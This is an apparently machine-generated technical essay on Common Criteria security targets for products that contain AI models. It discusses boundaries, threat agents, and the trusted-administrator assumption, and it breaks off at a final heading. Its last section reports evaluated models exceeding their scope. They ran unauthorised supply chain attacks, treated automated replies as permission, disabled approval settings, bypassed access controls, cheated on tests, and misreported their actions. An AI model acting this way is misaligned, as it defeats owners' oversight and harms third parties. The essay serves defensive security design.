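# Security targets for products that contain an AI model: boundaries and assumptions when the model itself may be the adversary

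## What a security target claims and what it assumes

The Common Criteria is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as routers, operating systems, integrated circuits and database software. A developer who wants an evaluation writes a security target, which describes what is to be evaluated, the threats it should withstand, the functions that withstand them, and the conditions its surroundings must meet. An independent laboratory then checks the product against the security target, but assumes without checking that the surroundings meet those conditions.

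That works well for a router in a locked room. It is less clearly sound for a product that contains a deployed AI model which may act against the product's owner, because some of the conditions the laboratory assumes may then depend on what the model does. Whether they do depends on the wording of particular documents, so it helps to know first what those documents contain and how much of them anyone verifies.

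### Who writes the documents and who checks them

Part 1 of CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), usually called CC:2022, sets out the standard's general model. CCMB, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, works for the countries that recognise one another's certificates. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish the same material as ISO/IEC 15408. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms that the two 2022 versions have the same content. ISO/IEC published a fifth edition of Part 1, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026.

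A protection profile sets out requirements for a type of product, and many developers can reuse it. A typical example is version 4.0 of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025) from the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), a working group with members from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities. The profile covers routers, firewalls, VPN gateways, switches and similar equipment. A security target covers one product, and that product's developer normally writes it. The developer may claim conformance to a protection profile, and the profile specifies how closely the security target must follow it.

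Once the security target is approved, evaluators in a licensed laboratory obtain the product, its guidance documents and any supporting equipment, and carry out the prescribed checks. They then reach a verdict of pass or fail, and the product needs a pass to be certified. They submit the verdict and their reasons to the evaluation authority, which runs the scheme and monitors the quality of the work done under it.

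A buyer learns from a certificate that an identified version of something met an identified security target. CCMB says that a result has meaning only in the context of the properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used. It also warns against presenting the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole. The buyer therefore needs to read the security target, which sets out the properties and the boundary.

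### The parts of a security target

The author first draws a boundary around the target of evaluation, or target for short, which is the software, firmware or hardware being evaluated, together with its guidance. The target can be a complete product, several products, or part of one. CCMB gives the example of a database application without the remote client software that normally comes with it. Everything outside the boundary is the operational environment, including any parts of the same product that the author left out.

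**Assets and threats.** An asset is anything the owner of the target values, such as the contents of a file. A threat is an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. Authors can also describe the agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. For example, one of CCMB's sample threats is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to copy confidential files from a company network. The network device profile contains eight threats.

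**Organisational security policies** are rules that an organisation or a legislator imposes whether or not a specific threat prompted them, for example that all government products must use the national encryption standard. The network device profile has only one, which requires the device to show administrators a banner with the conditions of use before they log in.

An assumption is a statement about the operational environment that must be true for the target to be secure. It can concern the premises (the consoles are in a restricted area), the people (users do not write down their passwords), the connections (the target never joins an untrusted network), or parts of the product outside the boundary. ND iTC makes twelve assumptions. Seven apply to every network device, and the rest apply only to virtual devices or to devices made of several components.

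Threats, policies and assumptions together form the security problem. The next parts of the document hold the solution.

**Objectives for the target** are plain-language goals that the target must achieve, such as keeping all files sent between it and a server confidential. **Environment objectives** are goals that the target's surroundings must achieve, such as training users and keeping strangers away from the machine. If the target relies on a third-party component for which no evaluation evidence is available, CCMB also puts that component in the environment and requires an environment objective that the component works as intended.

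The author then has to show which parts of the problem each objective addresses. Each objective must address at least one part, and no part may be left without an objective. Either kind of objective can address a threat or a policy, but only an environment objective can address an assumption.

**Functional requirements** restate the objectives for the target in standardised language, using a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard. This makes the objectives precise enough to test and lets a buyer compare two products whose developers describe the same thing in different words. Environment objectives stay in ordinary prose because no one will test them. The functional requirements also define the target's security functions, which are all the hardware, software and firmware needed to enforce those requirements correctly. These can be much less than the whole target.

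**Assurance requirements** set out how the evaluators gain confidence that the target meets its functional requirements. Evaluators may read design documents, inspect how the developer manages versions, run their own tests, or search for vulnerabilities. The depth varies widely. The network device profile requires a basic description of interfaces, independent conformance tests and a survey of vulnerabilities, but almost no examination of the developer's internal processes. The security target's author must justify the depth chosen, and CCMB considers a security target inconsistent if it names very capable threat agents but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

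### One threat, followed to its requirements

One of the eight threats in the network device profile is T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE, in which an attacker supplies a doctored software or firmware update that undermines the device's security. The alteration can go unnoticed if the device does not validate updates or validates them with weak cryptography.

A full security target would next state an objective, such as "the target installs only genuine updates". ND iTC's profile instead uses what the standard calls the direct rationale approach, in which the author maps threats directly to functional requirements and writes no objectives for the target. Three mandatory requirements address this threat.

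- FPT_TUD_EXT.1, "Trusted update", carries most of the weight. Administrators must be able to see which version is running and to start an update by hand, and the device must authenticate every update by a digital signature or a certificate before installing it. An application note adds that the device itself must verify the signature, so a developer cannot push this job out into the environment. (The letters FPT stand for the class of requirements that protect the security functions, and EXT marks a requirement that the community defined itself because the catalogue had none that fitted.)
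- FMT_SMF.1 lists the management functions that the device has to offer. Updating the device and verifying the signature before installation are on the list.
- FMT_MOF.1/ManualUpdate reserves the power to start a manual update for Security Administrators.

Two more requirements apply only to devices that check updates with certificates or install them automatically. Evaluators can test all of this, for example by offering the device an image with a bad signature or trying to start an update from an account without the administrator role.

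The signature check stops an outsider with an unsigned image, but ND iTC deliberately lets administrators install older versions of the software, since owners sometimes need to undo a faulty release. An old image can have a valid signature and also contain flaws that have since become public. Some devices also let administrators replace the key used to check signatures, after which the device would accept anything signed by the holder of the new key. In both cases the device satisfies the functional requirements but can still end up compromised. The profile covers this gap by assuming that administrators are trustworthy.

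This is deliberate, because somebody has to be able to update a router, and a signature scheme cannot distinguish a prudent rollback from a malicious one. As a result, the tested requirements extend only as far as a person, and everything beyond that point is assumed.

A second assumption relevant to the same threat is that an administrator updates the device regularly when the manufacturer publishes fixes. The corresponding environment objective repeats this assumption almost word for word. CCMB allows for this, noting that the demonstration can be straightforward when the problem and objective closely resemble each other. Here the demonstration is straightforward but circular, because it takes for granted that administrators install updates.

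### What follows from a pass

CCMB distinguishes whether an owner's security controls are sufficient from whether they are correct. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats by doing what their makers claim, and correct if they actually do what is claimed. Evaluators examine sufficiency for the whole solution, including the part assigned to the environment, but examine correctness only for the target.

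The claim of a security target is accordingly a conditional one. Write *F* for "the target meets its functional requirements", *E* for "the environment achieves its objectives", and *P* for "the security problem is solved", which means that all threats are countered, all policies enforced and all assumptions upheld. The author claims

*F* and *E* together imply *P*.

The evaluators check the argument for this implication, and they gain some confidence in *F* by carrying out the assurance requirements. They do nothing to establish *E*. After a pass, the buyer can therefore conclude "if *E*, then *P*", with as much confidence as the assurance requirements could supply. If *E* is false, the certificate contains no error, but it gives the buyer no reason to believe *P*.

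Three clauses of CCMB's text fix this arrangement, and anyone who judges a security target will need them.

Under clause 6.3.3.4.4, evaluators presume that the environment correctly implements the environment objectives. CCMB adds that buyers may check this by other means. If a security target requires that an untrusted network can reach an operating system only by file transfer, the buyer can install an evaluated firewall and configure it to enforce this. If it requires that administrative staff do not behave maliciously, the buyer can write penalties into their contracts. Neither step is part of the evaluation.

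In clause 7.1.1, CCMB calls the security problem "axiomatic", meaning that the standard does not cover how the author arrived at the threats, policies and assumptions. If the author overlooks a threat agent, the security target will contain no requirement against it for evaluators to check. CCMB notes that the usefulness of the evaluation results depends strongly on the quality of the problem definition, and advises authors to spend significant resources on getting it right.

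Clause 7.1.4 covers assumptions, which an evaluation treats as true. In CCMB's words, "they are not tested in any way". An author may therefore make assumptions only about the environment, never about the behaviour of the target of evaluation. The evaluation exists to examine claims about the target, and an author who could assume those claims could assume that the product is secure without any examination.

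Under the same clause, evaluating the security target as a document helps to detect assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of target and environment, and such assumptions can become unacceptable. An evaluator can therefore object to an assumption, but the objection rests on judging its plausibility on paper, not on inspecting the site. This modest safeguard is probably the most useful part of the clause for a product whose own model could break an assumption.

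| Part of the security target | What evaluators do with it |
|---|---|
| Threats and policies | Take them as given, and check that something answers each one |
| Assumptions | Take them as true, unless they are unrealistic for this type of target |
| Objectives for the target | Check that they solve their share of the problem and that functional requirements cover them |
| Environment objectives | Check that the argument works if they hold and, where the assurance requirements cover guidance, that the guidance passes them on to the customer |
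| Functional requirements | Check the target against them |
| Assurance requirements | Carry them out |

### Why the work is divided this way

CCMB gives reasons for leaving the environment out of the evaluation, and they are good ones for ordinary products. The criteria are suited to assessing IT products and how developers build and maintain them, not to inspecting buildings or vetting staff. Assessing correctness takes time and money, and assessing every control a product depends on could make evaluation unaffordable. Some of those controls, such as the firewall in front of the operating system, have also already been evaluated, so repeating the work would be wasteful.

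A router manufacturer sells the same router to a bank, a hospital and a university, and most of the rooms where it will stand have not been chosen when it is evaluated. The manufacturer can at best specify what such a room must be like. The customer can check the actual room, as can an accreditor, whose job is to authorise the operation of a system in its full environment, including the parts that are not IT. CCMB treats the evaluation result as one input to accreditation and leaves the rest of that process outside the standard.

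The division between claims and assumptions works because the truth of the assumptions does not depend on how the target behaves. With a router, people choose the room, hire the administrators and lock the door for their own reasons, and a fault in the router's software will not normally unlock the door. The standard does not require the security target's author to show this independence, and for a router nobody would think to ask for it.

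### Who can be a threat agent

An AI model can count as a threat agent, which is any entity with the potential to act adversely on the assets that the target protects. CCMB's examples are hackers, malicious users, well-meaning users who make mistakes, accidents and "computer processes", and one of its sample threats is a worm that degrades a network. A running AI model is a computer process. No definition requires a threat agent to have intentions, so an author can list a model without first deciding whether it has any.

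A threat agent can also be inside the target. CCMB defines a subject as an entity inside the target that performs operations on objects, as a running program does when it opens a file. Any entity can be a threat agent, so an author can name a component within the boundary as a source of threats to the rest of the target.

An administrator is an entity that has a level of trust with respect to all the policies that the security functions implement, and the definition does not require it to be human. CCMB notes that authors typically assume administrators always follow those policies, but that the level of trust varies between security targets. One of its sample threats is a system administrator who violates users' privacy. So an author may treat an entity with administrative powers as an adversary, at least for some purposes.

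Protection profiles make little use of this freedom. In the network device profile, the threats to communications come mainly from unauthorised outsiders, and the threat about failed security functions also involves an external entity exploiting the failure. The ND iTC states that it does not expect the device to withstand a malicious administrator. These choices are reasonable for a router, but if a developer carries them over to a product with an AI model, the security target will conform to the standard yet include no threat from the model.

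## Deciding where the model stands in relation to the boundary

Before writing any threats or assumptions, the writer of a security target for a product with an AI model has to decide whether the model is inside the boundary and what the product relies on it to do. The standard leaves the writer free to include only part of an AI feature. CCMB requires only that the security target clearly outline the physical and logical scope of the target of evaluation as the customer receives it.

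An agent is a model plus the software that lets it act through tools, and the two often run in different places. The software may run on the customer's server, send text to a model in a supplier's data centre, and carry out the commands that come back. The statement "the AI assistant is included" therefore doesn't make clear whether the model is inside the boundary.

### Four placements

CCMB uses "external entity" for a person or technical system that interacts with the target from outside the boundary. A model hosted by a supplier fits this description, as does a model on the customer's machine that the author left out of the target. The author may assume that such a model behaves well, because clause 7.1.4 allows assumptions about parts of the product outside the boundary. The author must then write an environment objective that upholds the assumption, and show that the target and a well-behaved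 model together counter the threats. The laboratory never examines the model, so the buyer learns nothing about it from the certificate.

The author may instead assume nothing about an external model and list it as a threat agent. The author must then show that the target withstands whatever the model can do through the interfaces it reaches, and the certificate covers this resistance. The boundary is the same as when the author relies on assumptions about the model, but the certificate gives the buyer far more assurance.

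A model can also be a subject inside the target but outside its security functions, as long as no functional requirement depends on its output. The author may assume nothing about how the model behaves and must show that the requirements hold whatever it does. This requires an access control policy that names the model's process as a subject, and security functions that the process cannot bypass or alter. If the product passes evaluation, the buyer has evidence, to the depth of the assurance requirements, that the rest of the target withstands this model, but not that the model's answers are accurate or its actions sensible.

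Including the model also ties the certificate to particular versions of it. CCMB requires every configuration that the target's guidance allows to meet the requirements. Suppose the guidance lets customers choose among three models. If the requirements hold whatever a model does, the author can argue that the three configurations don't differ in ways that matter for security. If they hold only for a well-behaved model, evaluators must examine all three, and another whenever the developer ships an update.

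A model is part of the security functions if a functional requirement depends on its output. This is the case, for example, when a product must not run destructive commands without approval and a model gives the approval. Calling the model a helper doesn't change this, because the security functions include everything relied on to enforce a requirement. Whoever writes the security target also cannot make assumptions about the model's behaviour. They have to state what the model must do, precisely enough to test, and the evaluators have to test it.

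Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) gives an idea of what such a requirement could look like. It covers a software library for building and running deep learning models, and includes a class of functional requirements for AI that Huawei wrote itself. One of these requires a hardening technique to keep an image classifier's accuracy above a threshold when an attacker slightly alters the images. In one test, ResNet50, a standard network, classified 94.93% of the original images correctly and none of the attacked ones. After hardening, it classified 43.55% of the attacked images correctly, above the threshold of 34.84%. A classifier that gets almost two in three attacked images wrong would therefore meet the requirement. Huawei's thresholds for defences are about four-fifths of its measured results, so they reflect what the technique achieved rather than what a buyer needs.

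An author could write a similar requirement for a filter, for example that it blocks 99% of the destructive commands in a given test set. But an agent can retry. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that learns from refusals would probably do better. A correctly implemented signature check, by contrast, rejects the same bad signature every time.

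*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) rejects this placement for agents that manage clusters of servers. It argues that a model is not a security boundary, because training, system prompts and input classifiers make misbehaviour less likely but guarantee nothing, and an adversary can find the cases where they fail. A security target's author who accepts this argument can still keep a model as a filter, provided that no functional requirement depends on it. The security target then treats the filter as an extra precaution and an untrusted subject.

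The last possible role for the model is administrator. A model holds this role if it can change the accounts, rules or keys on which the target's policies depend. CCMB's definition allows an administrator to be any entity, but ND iTC uses "Security Administrator" for a person with authorised access to configure and manage the device. A security target that claims conformance to the network device profile and gives this role to a model therefore relies on an assumption written for people.

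The model's location still determines what the author may assume. If the model logs in from outside the boundary, as a human operator would, the author may assume it is trustworthy, unless the evaluators reject this as unrealistic. If the model runs inside the boundary, the same assumption would be about the target's own behaviour, and clause 7.1.4 forbids it whatever the role is called.

If the security target treats the model as a trusted administrator, the author has to show little about it, and the buyer learns little, since an administrator can often switch off what the evaluators tested. If it treats the model as an untrusted administrator, the author must show that no use of the administrative powers can defeat the security policies, which usually means removing most of those powers. In Podala Narasimha's example for Kubernetes, which manages clusters of computers, an agent may change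 running applications, but it may not delete them, scale them to zero, or modify the areas that hold the control components and the agents themselves. An author would do better to describe such an agent as an ordinary user with a limited role.

### The dilemma in clause 7.1.4

As before, the author claims that a correct target (*F*) and a correct environment (*E*) together imply that the security problem is solved (*P*). Suppose the argument for *P* also depends on the model not acting against the product's owner (*G*).

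If the author leaves the model outside the boundary, *G* can be part of *E*. The argument is valid, but the evaluators take *G* as true and the certificate gives no assurance about it. If the author brings the model inside, *G* cannot be part of *E*, because CCMB allows no assumptions about the behaviour of the target. *G* has to follow from *F*, so the author needs a functional requirement that expresses *G* and the evaluators need a way to check it. They can check a signature function by giving it a bad signature. Checking that a model will not act against its owner is much harder, since a model could behave well throughout the tests and badly afterwards.

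The author of a security target can assume that the model behaves well or have its behaviour evaluated, but the assumption provides no assurance. Most developers will be tempted to exclude the model from the evaluation, because this costs less and makes a pass more likely. Excluding it is legitimate if the buyer understands that it was excluded. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when the evaluation covers an agent's software but not its model, because the certificate may then name an AI agent without covering the part that chooses its actions.

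The dilemma affects only claims that need *G*. If the target checks every command against fixed rules before running it, the claim that no forbidden command runs does not depend on the model's intentions, so the author does not need to assume or test anything about them. The model can then be either an untrusted external entity or an untrusted subject inside the target. The main difference is that if the model is inside, evaluators must also consider what its process can reach within the target, such as shared memory and files.

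It therefore makes sense to list the security claims before drawing the boundary, and to mark those that fail if the model misbehaves. Authors can rewrite many of these so that they hold even if it does. For example, "The agent makes only safe changes" can become "the target carries out only changes on the approved list". Other claims are hard to rewrite, such as a claim that the model's summary of a security log leaves out nothing important. For these, authors have to provide evidence about the model, state that the claim rests on an assumption, or drop the claim.

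### Where existing security targets put AI features

Few examples have been published, and the clearest ones leave the model out of the security target. In March 2025, the Swedish cybersecurity company Clavister announced that its firewall software cOS Core 15 had been certified at EAL4+, one of the standard's predefined packages of assurance requirements with some additions (Clavister, 2025). In June, the company clarified that the software's AI functionality is not part of the security target, which defines the scope of the certification (Clavister, 2025).

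The clarification is consistent with CCMB's warning about partial evaluations, but it calls the certified release "AI-powered software", which shows how easily the evaluated part can be confused with the whole product. A buyer of any such product should check whether the guidance for the evaluated configuration, which CCMB expects to be narrower than the product's general manual, permits the AI features. If it does, the features belong to the operational environment, and the buyer should look for the security target's assumptions about them.

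Huawei's security target for MindSpore comes closer to including AI, but it includes only the toolkit. The certification body, TrustCB (2024), describes the target of evaluation as a deep learning framework for training and inference. Huawei states that the evaluation concerns general methods of attacking and hardening models, not individual models. The application that uses a model is part of the environment. Under the assumption A.TRUSTED_AI_APPLICATION, that application uses the hardening functions properly, trains on a trusted dataset, and checks the format of inputs before the model processes them. Huawei also assumes that developers do not retrain the model while it is in use.

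The only threat in Huawei's document is an outsider who alters an image so that the model misclassifies it. The document thus treats the model as something to protect and does not cover what the model itself might do. That is reasonable for an image classifier without tools, but the document offers little help to someone writing a security target for an agent.

An assistant that comes with an operating system could be inside or outside the boundary. The Common Criteria protection profile for operating systems places the kernel, drivers and shared libraries inside, but only some of the bundled applications. An author who claims conformance to this profile should state whether the assistant is inside. No public security target appears to name a built-in language model or agent as a threat agent.

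### A model behind a supplier's interface

Many developers sell products that send text to a supplier's model over the internet and act on the reply. These developers have no design documents or source code for the model to give to evaluators. Clause 7.2.3, which covers third-party components without evaluation evidence, seems to place such a model in the environment, with an objective that it "works as intended". ISO/IEC (2024) kept this wording in the June 2024 draft of the standard's fifth edition.

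The rule suits a component with a specification, such as a time server. A model's supplier documents how to call it but usually cannot specify what it will return for every input, so the author has to say what "intended" means. If it means that the model follows the owner's instructions and does nothing else, the objective amounts to assuming *G* in full. A security target that also lists the model as a threat agent would then describe a threat and assume it never occurs.

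The author could instead treat the model as a possible attacker, just as someone writing a security target for a firewall treats a remote host on the internet. Nobody writes an objective that all internet hosts work as intended, because the firewall has to withstand the ones that attack it. The definition of an external entity covers a remote host and a remote model equally well.

The wording of clause 7.2.3 is the main obstacle. For composed products, CCMB defines a component as an entity that provides resources and services in a product. The model provides the agent's plans, so it looks like a third-party component, unlike an internet host, which provides nothing that the firewall needs. The clause makes no exception for components that the author distrusts.

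Two other passages support the author. Clause 7.2.3 describes environment objectives as measures that help the target provide its security functionality correctly, and a model that the target defends itself against gives no such help. Clause 7.2.5 rules out objectives that address no part of the security problem. If the target counters every threat without the model's help, an objective that the model works as intended would address no part of that problem unless the author invented an assumption for it.

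The better reading is probably that an author may class a supplier's model as an untrusted external entity as long as no step in the security argument relies on its output. If an evaluation authority still insists on the objective, the author can define the intended behaviour very narrowly: "The model service returns text, which the target treats as untrusted input." This satisfies the clause and concedes almost nothing. Agreeing the wording with the authority before the evaluation starts would be prudent.

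The threat model in Podala Narasimha's architecture is written in this way, although the architecture is not a security target. The model provider is outside the cluster's trust boundary. The design treats the model, the agent's process and any generated code as untrusted, and it assumes that a successful attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument. The trusted components are the cluster's control software, the operating system kernel, the gateway that checks tool calls, the policy engines and the identity provider. In a security target, each of these would have to be a security function or the subject of an environment objective. The paper is evidence that a designer can apply the classification consistently, but not that the resulting defences work, because it reports no measured attack success rates.

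A firewall can drop all traffic from an unknown internet host, but an agent product is useless if it ignores its model. The target has to accept some of the model's commands, so it must check the content of each one. In Podala Narasimha's design, every action passes through the gateway or the cluster's own interface, which authenticates it, checks its arguments against policy and logs it.

The product also sends logs, files and perhaps customer records to the model, and no function of the target can protect these once they reach the supplier. The author can restrict what the target sends or assume that the supplier keeps the data confidential, but evaluators can test only the restriction. Many products will need both. The assumption should then cover only confidentiality, because a general assumption that the service works as intended would also imply that the model's commands can be trusted.

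### One model in several roles

Placement depends on what the product uses the model for, so one model can have several placements at once. For example, a server management product might use a single supplier's model to plan maintenance work, review commands before they run, and log in at night as an administrator to install updates.

| Job | Placement | Entry in the security target | What a pass tells the buyer |
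|---|---|---|---|
| Planning maintenance | Untrusted external entity | A threat that the model issues harmful commands, and functional requirements that limit which commands the target accepts | The target enforces those limits, to the depth of the evaluation |
| Reviewing commands | External entity that the target relies on | An environment objective that the reviews are correct | Nothing about the reviews |
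| Installing updates | External administrator, assumed trustworthy | An assumption and an environment objective that the model does not misuse the role | Nothing about the model, and the tested protections may fail if it misuses the role |

The reviewer is not a security function because it runs at the supplier, and security functions are by definition part of the target. No functional requirement can therefore cover its verdicts, so that part of the protection rests on an untested objective. A developer who wants the review evaluated has to bring a reviewing mechanism inside the boundary.

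A single assumption that "the model works as intended" would cover all three jobs. A buyer who accepted it because a poor maintenance plan does little harm would also have accepted it for the administrator. With three separate assumptions, the buyer can reject the one about the administrator, for example by having a person install the updates, and keep the other two.

Separate entries are still not enough, because the model's roles affect one another. Whatever leads the model to propose a harmful command may also lead it to approve that command, so the author cannot count the review as an independent check. Limits on planning offer little protection if the same model can remove them at night. The author should therefore describe the model as a threat agent with the combined powers of all its roles, unless the target can keep those roles separate.

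One model may also act for several people. CCMB defines a role as a set of rules for the interactions allowed between a user and the target, so an agent that serves both a clerk and an administrator would need different rules for each. Podala Narasimha proposes that each request carry a credential naming both the person and the agent, and that the tools permit only what both may do. A clerk then cannot use the agent to gain an administrator's powers, and the agent cannot use those powers in a task for the clerk. Evaluators could test this by having the agent attempt an administrator's task with a credential that names the clerk.

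## Checking the assumption that administrators are trusted

The network device profile's assumption that administrators are trustworthy, A.TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR, combines several claims, some of which are much harder to support when the administrator is a model.

### The assumption, clause by clause

ND iTC assumes that Security Administrators are trusted and act in the best interest of the organisation's security. "Trusted" describes the owner's attitude, and an owner can trust an administrator who does not deserve it. The matching environment objective, OE.TRUSTED_ADMIN, has the same weakness, because administrators "are trusted to follow" the guidance but may not follow it. The security argument works only if both statements mean that the trust is justified.

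The assumption includes that administrators are appropriately trained, which for a person would mean taking a course on the device. A model's supplier instead trains it by adjusting it on large amounts of text and practice tasks, which may not include this device's guidance. The owner can provide a reasonable equivalent of the course by adding the guidance to the model's instructions and checking on a spare device whether the model carries out the procedures correctly.

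The assumption is also that administrators follow policy and guidance. An owner can test whether a model does this, but only on a sample of inputs. An agent that administers routers reads log entries, support tickets and device names, and an attacker who can write text into any of these may be able to steer the agent in a way that no test covered.

Administrators must choose strong passwords and credentials. An agent that calls a random number generator will probably do this better than most people. Administrators must also fully validate a certificate authority's certificate before loading it into the device's trust store, because the device will then accept any certificate that authority issues. ND iTC gives offline verification as an example of how to validate it. A person can phone the authority and compare fingerprints, but an agent that works only through network tools cannot, unless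 a person gives it the fingerprint.

The next claim is that administrators lack malicious intent. Intent separates an attack from a mistake when the administrator is a person, but for a model, a clause about actions works better: the administrator does not use the role's powers against the owner's policy. A model can violate that clause because it pursues its own goal, an attacker has steered it, or it has misread its task.

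Finally, the profile states that the device need not withstand a malicious administrator, which limits what the device has to do without asserting anything about administrators. According to the introduction to the profile's assumptions, the profile therefore contains no requirements against the associated threats. If the assumption is false, the buyer cannot rely on any defence that a laboratory has tested for this purpose.

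Several other assumptions depend on administrators. A.LIMITED_FUNCTIONALITY assumes that they will not install unrelated software, even if an interface would let them. They are also assumed to install updates, clear keys from discarded equipment and, for devices made of several components, ensure that someone checks that every component and its audit functions are running. A.VS_TRUSTED_ADMINISTRATOR extends this trust to whoever administers the virtualisation system on which a virtual device runs. An agent that manages a company's virtual machines may therefore be a trusted administrator of its virtual routers even if nobody decided that it should be.

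### Why profiles make this assumption

The assumption is at least as old as the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for general-purpose operating systems. The profile assumes that administrative personnel "are not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile" and follow the administrator documentation (A.NO_EVIL_ADM), and that one or more competent people manage the system (A.MANAGE). NSA intended it for a well-managed, non-hostile community of users, and acknowledged that it does not fully address malicious administrators or developers. ND iTC's version, published 26 years later, is much the same but more detailed.

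The assumption that administrators are trusted has lasted because somebody has to create accounts, replace expired certificates and restore the router after a failed update, and anyone with these powers can defeat most of its protections. Adding a control over the administrator shifts the trust to whoever configures that control. A small office may have only one person who can do this work. Assuming that this person is honest is much cheaper than building a router that can withstand a dishonest administrator, and it is probably the right choice for most buyers.

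### What backs the assumption for people

Owners can support the assumption in several ways. Employers check references and sometimes criminal records. CCMB gives the example of a contract that penalises malicious behaviour. The login banner in the network device profile serves a similar purpose, because it can display legal terms that administrators accept by accessing the device. An administrator who breaks such terms risks dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution. These measures do not stop every dishonest insider, but they give the owner reasons for confidence that do not depend on how the router works.

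The closest equivalent to vetting a model is testing it before deployment. An employer can ask about a person's years of conduct in real jobs, but a tester sees the model only in situations the tester has set up, which the model may recognise as tests. The result also applies only to the version tested, which the supplier may replace without the owner noticing.

Contracts can bind the supplier, and penalties give it a reason to test and correct its model. Penalties may also compensate the owner for damage. But the model is not a party to the contract, and it cannot consent to the terms in a login banner, which it processes like any other text.

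Sanctions have the weakest counterpart for an AI agent. The owner can revoke the agent's access or change supplier, which limits further damage. Nobody knows whether the threat of this would deter a model, and a model that responded might hide its misbehaviour instead of avoiding it.

Having several administrators also gives less protection when they are all copies of one model. If one of ten human administrators is dishonest, the others may notice, but ten copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a text that misleads one may well mislead them all.

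### An agent with an administrator's account

Suppose a company gives an agent a Security Administrator account on its routers so that it can apply configuration changes at night. The network device profile then gives the company no assurance against several attacks, because they are now authorised management:

- The agent can return the device to an older, vulnerable image or, on some devices, replace the key that checks updates.
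- It can replace existing credentials with ones that an attacker holds. ND iTC lists this as part of the threat T.SECURITY_FUNCTIONALITY_COMPROMISE, but the countermeasures restrict key management to Security Administrators, and the agent is one.
- It can load a certificate authority that vouches for an impostor's server.
- If the device lets administrators configure auditing, the agent can record less or send the records elsewhere.

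A laboratory's finding that only Security Administrators can do these things offers no protection from this agent.

Undetected activity (T.UNDETECTED_ACTIVITY) is the hardest threat to apply when an administrator is the threat agent. ND iTC defines it as a threat agent accessing or changing the device's security functionality "without Administrator awareness". If the threat agent is the only administrator, it cannot pose this threat by definition, because it is aware of its own actions. If there are also human administrators, it is unclear from the definition whose awareness counts.

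The agent also affects whether people notice an outsider's attack. The profile requires the device to generate audit records and be able to send them to a trusted server, but makes the function for viewing stored records on the device optional. If the company has the agent read the records and report anything unusual, its staff know only what the agent reports. Where a security target for such a product refers to awareness, it should therefore name the human role it means.

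### Do current models stay within their authorised scope?

The best-known recent evidence comes from a simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model before its public release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block attacks, turned off. Astra completed a software supply chain attack outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

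Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For an administrator, this behaviour matters as much as the headline figure, because asking for permission protects the owner only if the agent cannot proceed without a real answer.

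Models have also exceeded their scope outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in July 2026. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI had given the agents live internet access and acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

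Less serious rule-breaking is common. The Decoder reports that all five models in another AISI study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope, both of which owners want in an administrator. The decision concerned one model, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest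 cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this model, without the public version's safeguards, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had told it to break in, so the result is evidence of skill rather than disobedience, but it suggests how capable a misbehaving administrator could be.

OpenAI says that in its own alignment evaluations GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks carried over to an agent that did 200 administrative tasks a night, the owner could expect one serious flag roughly every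 eight days. In one flagged case, the model turned off the setting that required approval for each action. In another, it bypassed access controls to create users directly in a database.

These figures don't measure how likely a deployed agent is to misuse an administrator account. AISI gave its agents offensive tasks in a setting that drew on earlier incidents, and it says the main limitation of the September result is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. In normal use, OpenAI's classifiers might have stopped many of the attacks, but they might not help much with an ordinary administrative command such as turning off a log, which does not necessarily look like an attack. OpenAI also says, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

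An author can list a threat agent that is a credible possibility without estimating its probability. OpenAI treats both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as routes to severe cyber harm. This would give evaluators good reason to object under clause 7.1.4 to the assumption that a model with full administrator rights always stays within its authority.

### A profile that lists administrators as a threat

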